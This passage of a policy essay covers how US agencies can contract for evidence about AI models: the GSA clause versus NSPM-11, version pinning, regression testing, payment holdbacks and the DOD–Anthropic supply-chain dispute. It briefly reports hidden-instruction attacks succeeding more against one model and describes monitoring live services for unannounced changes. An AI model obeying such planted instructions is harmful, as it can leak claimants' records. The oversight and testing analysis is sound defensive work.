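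NSPM-11, the national security memorandum that President Trump signed in June, sets a much stricter goal. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that missions depend on, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval."

| | GSA's clause | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Language models that handle government data under contracts with the clause | AI systems that national security missions depend on |
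| Which changes count | Material changes that make the model worse in listed ways | Any material modification |
| When the government learns of a change | Within seven days after the contractor identifies it | Before it happens |
| Government approval | Not required | Required |
| How it binds suppliers | Directly, as a contract term | Through contract clauses or other means that agencies must arrange |

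NSPM-11 is hard to satisfy with a promise alone because it uses the word "capability." A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it regardless of what it has signed. To remove that capability, an agency would have to run the model on computers it controls, or hold a technical lock that stops new versions from loading. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes contract termination as the backstop, but termination only punishes a change after the company has made it.

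Requiring prior approval would have slowed OpenAI's faulty update to GPT-4o, but also its repair. If a supplier needs permission to withdraw a bad version, an official who can grant it must be reachable at any hour. The GSA clause lets a supplier act at once, which is better in an emergency, but it leaves the agency exposed to changes that nobody has recognized as harmful.

### Who decides that a change is material

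Under GSA's clause, the contractor makes the first judgment. It has to identify the change and decide that both the change and the harm are material. A contractor that runs few tests will identify few harmful changes and send few notices. The seven-day rule also excludes changes that improve a model on average, although such a change may make the model worse at one agency's tasks.

Earlier drafts relied less on this judgment. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft, required 30 days' notice before a contractor added an AI provider or materially changed an existing one. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2026), the June draft required the same notice for changes such as swapping providers or reducing data protection controls. Neither Will nor Zava mentions such a rule when describing the final clause.

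Contractors had practical objections to the drafts. GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) warned that small businesses using frequently updated platforms might struggle to keep up with the notices. A reseller also cannot report a change it doesn't know about. When an outside provider retires a model, the final clause gives the contractor five business days after learning of it to tell the agency.

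NSPM-11 does not define "materially modify" or specify which official must approve a modification. An agency could treat every edit to an instruction as material and get more approval requests than it can handle, or it could treat only a new model as material and miss a change like Grok's.

A contract can avoid much of this argument by requiring the supplier to report every planned change to the five parts of the service in advance, without deciding whether it matters. Tests the agency chose beforehand would then determine how much evidence to renew. A supplier that adjusts its routing every hour could agree on a permitted range, such as sending no more than 20 percent of conversations to the small model, and report only changes outside that range.

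### A workable procedure

The contract should first let the agency pin a version, which means keeping it in use until the agency chooses to switch. The agency needs to pin the whole configuration it tested, because the supplier could still change the instructions or the filter if only the weights were pinned. It also needs to log which configuration handled each conversation.

GSA's clause also asks contractors to make reasonable efforts to let agencies use a replacement alongside the existing model for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. The contractor must also make best efforts to provide tools for the agency to run automated tests of the service as its staff use it. These rights are useful if the agency has tests ready. Without tests, according to Zava, the agency is only waiting for the replacement to take effect.

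The benefits agency could keep an automated regression suite of 3,000 conversations and run it overnight before accepting any change. A suite of this size is enough to reveal common faults. If the old version fails to answer 5 percent of legitimate questions and the new one fails to answer 7 percent, failures would rise from about 150 to 210, which is hard to explain by chance.

Rare disclosures are harder to detect. If the disclosure rate has risen to 1 in 1,000, the suite has a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. If it has risen to only 1 in 5,000, still twice the agency's limit, the chance is 45 percent. A night with no detected disclosures is therefore a reason to continue with a change, but it can't replace the full test of 30,000 conversations.

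The suite can also raise false alarms. An agent that discloses a record in 1 of 20,000 conversations, half the permitted rate, has a 14 percent chance of doing so at least once in 3,000. The agency could respond to a first disclosure by running another 3,000 conversations with new questions, and order a full retest only if it sees a second. That would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 2 percent and still catch a rise to 1 in 1,000 about 90 percent of the time.

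Some changes should trigger more testing even if the suite finds nothing.

| Change | Testing before use |
|---|---|
| New weights | Full retest of the agent and its filter |
| New system instructions | Overnight suite plus tests of the situations they mention; full retest if they affect access to records |
| New safety filter | Overnight suite plus the test with 300 known disclosures |
| New or altered tool | Overnight suite plus inspection of the limit on records |
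| New routing | Tests of every model that may answer, at the new shares |

The safety case shows which evidence a change affects. If the supplier replaces only the filter, the agency can keep its results on how often the model attempts a disclosure. New model weights may invalidate the filter's results as well, because the new model might word disclosures in a way the filter misses.

The agency also needs to look for unannounced changes. It could ask the live service 300 routine questions every night. If the agent usually fails to answer about 15 and one night fails to answer 40, something has probably changed. The supplier will see these questions, so the agency should vary them and keep them separate from the questions in its full retest.

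If a change causes problems after release, the agency should be able to roll back to the last approved configuration the same day. The supplier therefore has to keep the old configuration running, and the agency should practice the switch beforehand. Rolling back one part may not help if another has changed. For instance, nobody has tested the old model with a new database tool.

Incident reports have to cover faulty model behavior as well as security breaches. GSA's first draft required a report within 72 hours of a confirmed or suspected incident, but it used a legal definition from information security that might not cover an agent that starts giving people wrong advice. NSPM-11's definition of AI incident response is broader and includes unintentional loss of performance and technical malfunctions. The benefits agency could require a report within 24 hours of any confirmed disclosure,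 rollback or unannounced change. The report would list the affected versions and dates so that staff could find the conversations and warn the people concerned.

### A release every two months and a test of six weeks

Suppose the supplier releases a new model every two months (about 61 days) and a full retest takes 42 days. If the agency switches to each new model on release day, it has test results for that model for only the last 19 days before the next release. The table compares this policy with three others, assuming that the agency starts testing on release day and every version passes.

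| Policy | Days a year on a version not fully tested | Greatest age of the version in use | Days of testing a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on release day | 252 | 61 days | 252 |
| Switch when a 30-day overlap ends | 72 | 91 days | 252 |
| Switch after passing the retest | 0 | 103 days | 252 |
| Retest and adopt every second release | 0 | 164 days | 126 |

GSA's minimum of 30 days would leave the agency 12 days short at each release. If the supplier treated the releases as minor versions and gave only 15 days, the shortfall would be 27 days each time, or 162 days a year. The supplier has some freedom to do this, because it usually decides what to call a new version.

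Switching only after a successful retest closes the gap, but it keeps the testers busy for more than two thirds of the year and leaves little time for repairs. If a version fails on day 42 and the supplier takes a week to repair it, a second full test would end on day 91, a month after the next release. The agency would do better to skip the failed version and test its successor. The version already in use would then have to remain available until it was 164 days old, the same as under the policy of adopting every second release.

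The benefits agency should therefore ask the supplier to keep each approved version available for at least six months after its release, and plan to adopt every second release. It would have time to test an extra release if one contained an important improvement. Two failures in a row would keep the old version in use for 225 days, so the contract should also let the agency extend the six-month period at a price agreed in advance.

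The agency could avoid the delay if the supplier gave it the finished model six weeks before public release. It could then complete the test in time to switch models on release day. But developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, and a late change to the weights would require another test.

Commercial vendors sometimes give more notice than in this example. According to Zava, Anthropic gave customers 61 days' notice on September 30, 2026, that it would retire a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had released that model a year earlier. A 42-day test would fit within the notice period with 19 days to spare, provided the replacement was ready at the start and passed the first time. OpenAI planned to shut down its own evaluation tools on November 30, the same day that model retired, so a buyer that had built its regression suite on those tools would have had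 to rebuild it elsewhere.

### What a frozen version costs

An agency that keeps an old version of a model also keeps its faults. Gray Swan's hidden instructions were about three times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A buyer that kept Sol for another six weeks while testing Astra would have accepted this weakness to avoid any undiscovered ones in the newer model.

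The balance shifts further once attackers know about a flaw. Suppose they find a wording that extracts ten claimants' records a day, and the supplier immediately repairs it for its other customers. If the benefits agency waits 42 days for a full retest, attackers will extract 420 records, although the agency's limit is about 50 disclosures a year.

The contract should therefore require the supplier to repair serious security flaws in the pinned version, and set out a faster way to approve those repairs. If a new filter can block the attack, the agency can leave the weights unchanged, run the regression suite overnight, install the filter the next day and test it more fully afterwards. If the repair requires new weights, the agency could have staff check every reply until the full retest is complete, or suspend the agent.

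Officials under pressure to modernize may be tempted to call every update a security fix. The agency could discourage this by requiring a named official to sign each emergency approval, and by having the approval expire after six weeks unless the updated model has passed the full retest.

An agency that freezes its model also misses improvements in ability, which works against NSPM-11's demand for rapid access to the newest models. With a new model every two months, an agency that adopts every second release would be two releases behind just before each switch. That may be acceptable for answering questions about benefits, but it is more serious for a team defending networks against attackers who use the latest models. The supplier will also want to be paid for the computers it uses to keep old versions running.

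### Approving changes in advance

American medical device regulators face a similar problem with AI that reads scans or monitors patients. Since 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. It can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan still needs a new review.

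The benefits agency could approve changes in a similar way. The contract might allow any new filter that catches all 300 known disclosures and passes the overnight suite, and any routing within the agreed range. For national security systems, a plan like this could meet NSPM-11's requirement for knowledge and approval without an official signing every small update.

This approach works less well for new weights. The maker of a device that detects one disease can often say in advance what a retrained version should do and test for it. A frontier model has many more uses, and its developer may not know which behaviors a new round of training will change. The agency can approve the test in advance, but it should approve the model only after seeing the results.

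## Payment terms that reward evidence, and the limits of buying power

The payment terms have to make good evidence worth more to the supplier than it costs to produce. If the supplier earns more by skipping the work, an agency may still get weak evidence even after defining the safety claim precisely, securing the right to inspect the evidence and planning for every update.

### What a holdback is worth

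Suppose an agency buys an AI system for $50 million. The supplier can spend $4 million on evidence, which includes designing and running demanding tests, fixing the faults they reveal and documenting the results. This raises the system's chance of passing the agency's acceptance test from 40 percent to 95 percent. If the agency pays the full price on delivery whether or not the system passes, the supplier gets nothing back for its $4 million.

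With a holdback, the agency keeps part of the price until the system passes. A 15 percent holdback withholds $7.5 million. The evidence raises the supplier's chance of collecting that money by 55 percentage points, which is worth about $4.1 million (0.55 × $7.5 million). The supplier therefore gains slightly by doing the work. With a 10 percent holdback, the same evidence is worth only $2.75 million, and a supplier that cares only about this contract will skip it. The break-even holdback is about 14.5 percent.

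These figures hold only if the agency keeps the holdback when the system fails. Officials who need the system urgently may waive the test and pay anyway. If they do this for a share w of failures, the evidence is worth only 0.55 × (1 − w) times the holdback.

| Holdback | Value of the evidence if the agency never waives | If it waives half of failures | If it always waives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% ($5 million) | $2.75 million | $1.4 million | $0 |
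| 15% ($7.5 million) | $4.1 million | $2.1 million | $0 |
| 30% ($15 million) | $8.25 million | $4.1 million | $0 |

An agency that waives half of its suppliers' failures needs twice the holdback to give them the same incentive, and no holdback is large enough if the agency always waives. The 15 percent holdback is barely large enough, since even a 4 percent chance of a waiver makes the evidence unprofitable for the supplier. Suppliers can judge that chance from an agency's past behavior. A company that had seen DOD pay a median of 90 percent of its award fees would not have expected it to be strict.

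The penalty for failing a test must also be more than a delay in payment. Suppose a supplier that fails can repair the system, retake the test six months later and then collect the full $7.5 million. Producing the evidence at the start costs $4 million. If the supplier skips that work, the system has a 60 percent chance of failing, in which case the supplier must pay the $4 million anyway, plus $375,000 in interest if it borrows at 10 percent a year. Skipping the work therefore costs about $2.6 million on average, less than doing it at the start. The agency can remove this advantage by permanently keeping a little over $2.5 million of the holdback after a first failure.

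The acceptance test also has to be hard to pass without the extra evidence. If the system would pass 90 percent of the time without it, a 15 percent holdback makes the evidence worth only $375,000 to the supplier. As the multitask model predicts, the supplier will concentrate on whatever the test measures, so the test should cover every harm the agency cares about.

### Terms that support the holdback

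Bidders will add the cost of evidence to their prices, so the agency pays for it in the end. It can pay openly by pricing testing separately in the contract. If the agency pays $3 million of the $4 million this way, the supplier has only $1 million to recover, and a holdback of less than 4 percent is enough. The contract should return unspent test money to the agency, because a supplier that could keep it or spend it on features would have a reason to test less. The agency should pay according to a test plan its testers have approved, so the supplier cannot spend the money on routine tests.

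Staged access lets the agency expand the use of a system as evidence accumulates. The benefits agency could start with staff checking every reply, then let the agent answer 10 percent of claimants by itself, and then all of them. If a fault discloses a record in 1 of 1,000 conversations, it will disclose about one record a week in the 10 percent stage and ten in full use. Each expansion also rewards the supplier, which matters most when the price is too low for a holdback to work. A developer that charges $1 is hoping for many regular users, and the agency can withhold those users until the tests are done.

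As with weapons, a test official outside the program office should decide whether the system has passed. If the agency urgently needs a system that has failed, a senior official could authorize limited use in writing until a set date, but the agency would not release the holdback. DOD did something similar in 2024 when it accepted F-35s that could not be used in combat and withheld $5 million per jet.

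The contract should also measure the delivery date from the start of testing. If testing is planned to take six months and the supplier hands over the system three months late, delivery moves three months later and testing still gets six months. Whoever caused the delay should pay for it, including the agency if it changed its requirements. A penalty for late handover might tempt the supplier to submit an unfinished version, so the testers need a short list of checks that a system must pass before the test period begins. The contract can set a final date on which a senior official must extend the work, cancel it or accept the risk of proceeding.

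Emergencies are the best argument against these requirements. A cyber defense team facing an attack may be safer with a partly tested tool than with none. An agency can allow for this by signing an authorization for limited use, but if it signs one for every purchase, it has in effect abolished the testing requirement.

### How much leverage a government has

A government has limited leverage over frontier AI developers because they build their products mainly for commercial customers. DOD's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was capped at $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

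Suppose a developer earns $100 million a year from a government, $30 million of it profit. The developer will probably accept a demand for logs and tests that costs $5 million, but it will refuse a demand that delays every release by a month if the delay costs $100 million in commercial sales. A government can therefore use a purchase contract to pay for evidence about its own use, but it has much less influence over how the developer treats everyone else.

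An exception arises when selling one product to all customers is cheaper than making a special government version. Tillipman gives the example of Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into all their products than to maintain separate lines, and other large buyers began to ask for the same accessibility documents. A safety test might spread in this way if it cost little to repeat, but a safeguard that commercial customers dislike probably would not.

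Evidence on whether demanding terms drive suppliers away is mixed. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed decision-makers at AI companies and then interviewed some of them. The companies saw DOD as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules, which Bowne counts among the biggest obstacles. They preferred flexible, negotiated contracts that DOD awarded quickly over contracts with fixed requirements and unfamiliar regulations. They might still be willing to provide safety evidence, and a negotiated contract can include a holdback. The research predates most of the government's purchases of frontier models.

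Companies sounded more hostile in their comments on the June draft of GSA's clause for language models. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, counted more than 75 comments. Palantir, which sells software that runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Some companies warned that they might have to seek government contracts outside GSA. If they did, the government might keep these suppliers but would lose the common terms.

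Many objections concerned responsibility for someone else's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that most contractors use or integrate a language model owned by another company, and cannot force the developer to disclose information or change its standard terms. The coalition asked GSA not to hold a contractor liable when a developer refuses to cooperate. The complaint is reasonable, but a complete exemption would leave nobody answerable to the agency for the model. The agency would do better to get the evidence directly from the developer, or to buy only from resellers that already have it.

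These comments are weak evidence about safety testing, because companies that comment on a draft have reason to exaggerate the harm it would do, and many of the comments were about data ownership and political neutrality. The clause has been in force for less than two months, which is too short to see whether anyone has left.

Costly evidence probably favors large suppliers. Evidence that costs $4 million adds 8 percent to a $50 million contract but 80 percent to a $5 million one. A small company may also struggle to wait a year for 15 percent of its revenue. Nvidia argued that GSA's draft would exclude developers of open-weight models, because a publisher with no connection to the government could not meet obligations passed down to it. But some of the strongest objections came from very large companies, so strict terms do not always suit large suppliers. Agencies can reduce the disadvantage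 to small companies by paying for tests themselves and sharing the results. The government already shares security assessments of cloud services through FedRAMP, so each agency does not have to repeat the whole analysis.

### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

Competition among developers gives an agency leverage, but the agency may use it to remove a supplier's safety limits. DOD's dispute with Anthropic began this way. Court documents call DOD the Department of War, the name the Trump administration has used since September 2025.

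American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for DOD allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how DOD used the model.

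In fall 2025, DOD asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every DOD contract for AI services. At a meeting on February 24, he gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept. If it refused, DOD would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

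Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that DOD would apply the label. He made the formal determination on March 3. Three days later DOD's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

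DOD argued that the government, not a vendor, decides how the military uses what it buys. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. DOD's lawyers later cited Anthropic's public criticism in arguing that the department could not trust the company to ensure the integrity of its models. At a May hearing, two appeals judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and DOD's distrust of the vendor might be reason enough to see a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Commanders also have good reason to avoid equipment whose permitted uses depend on how a company reads a contract.

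Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. It objected to mass surveillance partly because AI enables forms of surveillance that existing laws did not anticipate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that military decisions belong to DOD and offered to help it switch suppliers.

DOD had based the label on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, which reached opposite results.

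| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Law behind the label | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly all claims | DOD, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism | The law covers what a supplier does, whatever its motive |

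In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after delivery. DOD backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after announcing the label. Lin ruled that the government had violated the company's rights to free speech and due process, but noted that DOD was free to choose another supplier.

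The D.C. Circuit gave more weight to DOD's judgment on national security. The 2018 law defines a supply chain risk partly as the risk that someone will "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its use. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read these words as not requiring bad intent. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with deception and sabotage. She warned that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk for being willing to enforce restrictions that DOD considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, says the ruling treats openly agreed license terms like hostile acts.

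On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling stands for now. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

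The dispute matters for safety assurance because a restriction on use, such as Anthropic's on autonomous warfare, can be a supplier's honest statement that it lacks evidence its model is fit for that use. If a supplier can lose its government business for insisting on such a restriction, it has a reason to keep its doubts to itself or to claim that its model is fit for uses it has not tested.

But Anthropic's restriction would have barred DOD from the use even if later tests had shown Claude to be reliable. A contract could provide a warning without a ban by having the supplier list the uses it has not shown to be safe, and requiring an official who wants one of them to order tests and sign for the result. DOD would then make the final decision, with the supplier's warning on record. That might have settled the argument over weapons, but it would not have settled the one over surveillance,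 which was about people's rights as well as the model's reliability.

### Voluntary tests as conditions of sale

The rules for buying AI can also impose restrictions that no law requires. Executive Order 14409 rules out a licensing requirement, but Tillipman argues that agencies can create something close to one because the government is the largest buyer and writes the rules for selling to it.

Congress could do this openly with a purchasing law like Section 508. The White House could do it through purchasing guidance and changes to acquisition regulations. FedRAMP, for example, began as OMB guidance on cloud services, soon became a practical requirement for selling them to agencies, and only later gained a basis in law. Individual agencies could also write the tests into their requests for proposals.

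An agency can have this effect without making the tests compulsory. Suppose it scores bids out of 100 and gives 10 points to developers that have been through the government's tests. A developer that has not taken part must then score more than 10 points higher on everything else to beat one that has. Most serious bidders will then take part, and the agency can make participation a minimum condition for the next contract without excluding many of them.

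Tillipman objects to how a testing requirement could arise, not to testing itself. It could grow out of thousands of separate purchases, with a classified threshold and no public debate. A losing bidder could challenge the published terms of a purchase, but probably not the secret benchmark. Industry had more influence over the executive order. Calls from technology leaders reportedly led the White House to cancel a signing ceremony, and the version Trump signed 12 days later cut the government's early access to models from 90 days to 30.

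The prediction rests mainly on voluntary programs that became requirements. Without comparing them to programs that stayed voluntary, it is hard to say how likely this outcome is. There are signs of movement toward requirements, though. In September, leading developers promised to work with independent auditors. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force had set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire independent auditors.

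The case for making safety reviews a condition of federal contracts is strong. A government that requires crash tests for the vehicles it buys can reasonably require tests of a model that will handle benefit claims or military plans. Most agencies cannot test a frontier model themselves, as Tillipman accepts, so a central review would save each of them from trying. If 20 agencies would each spend $300,000 on the same general tests, one review costing $1 million would save $5 million. A condition of sale is also milder than a license, because a developer that refuses the review can still sell to everyone else. Agencies can adopt such a condition without waiting for Congress.

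The quality of the review depends on the office that runs it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposed framework that would require models to pass an evaluation. It concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. It suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. If the office falls behind, agencies will either wait months for new models or start granting waivers, which would weaken the review just as they weaken a holdback.

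Purchasing rules can go through a public process. GSA took two rounds of comments on its clause and changed it substantially. But Hegseth changed the terms of DOD's AI contracts with a memorandum. Advocates of safety reviews should want the slower public process, because officials can remove a safety condition by memorandum as easily as they can add one.

### Harms that a purchase contract does not reach

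A contract mainly protects the parties that sign it. If the benefits agent reveals a claimant's address to a violent relative, the agency can withhold payment from the supplier, but this does not compensate the claimant. The agency could add a term requiring the supplier to compensate claimants, but it would have to want that term enough to bargain for it.

Other harms lie outside government contracts. A criminal with an ordinary subscription might use the same model to attack a hospital's computers. The developer might lose control of a model inside the company before selling it. A company might never sell to governments, or might publish weights that anyone can download. People in other countries can suffer such harms without any say in an American contract. Better acceptance tests would not help them unless the developer chose to apply the same safeguards everywhere.

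Legislation can bind developers whether or not they want government business. By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Backers | What sets it apart |
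|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for harm to third parties |

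The MONITOR Act would do by law what Tillipman fears agencies will do through purchasing. A licensing system puts more power in one office, but Congress has to debate it in public and can give developers a right to appeal. The FRONTIER Act has already changed during such a debate. When Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it in July, it included independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size. It was also meant to replace differing state rules with national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), but the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place.

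Developers try to shape these laws as well as their contracts. Anthropic, which had fought DOD over the company's safety limits, circulated its own draft bill in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than under current law.

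The SAFE AI Act comes closest to filling the gap for third parties, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against people outside the contract. Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent harm even when no customer asks it to. It works less well when a catastrophe costs more than the company is worth, or when nobody can prove which model caused the damage. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks liability for severe harms would attach consequences to the other duties in such a framework, but would also be the hardest part to turn into a workable standard. Most of the Act's measures would not start for 18 months, during which a developer that releases a model every two months would release nine more.

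Even if Congress passed all three proposals, a federal regulator would not find out whether the benefits agent leaks records, because that depends on the agency's own database, instructions and claimants. The agency would therefore still need its acceptance test and holdback.

Some harms come from uses that the government wants, such as surveillance. An agency has little reason to accept contract limits on its own conduct, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it risky for a supplier to insist on them. To protect the people under surveillance, Congress would have to restrict agencies as well as developers.
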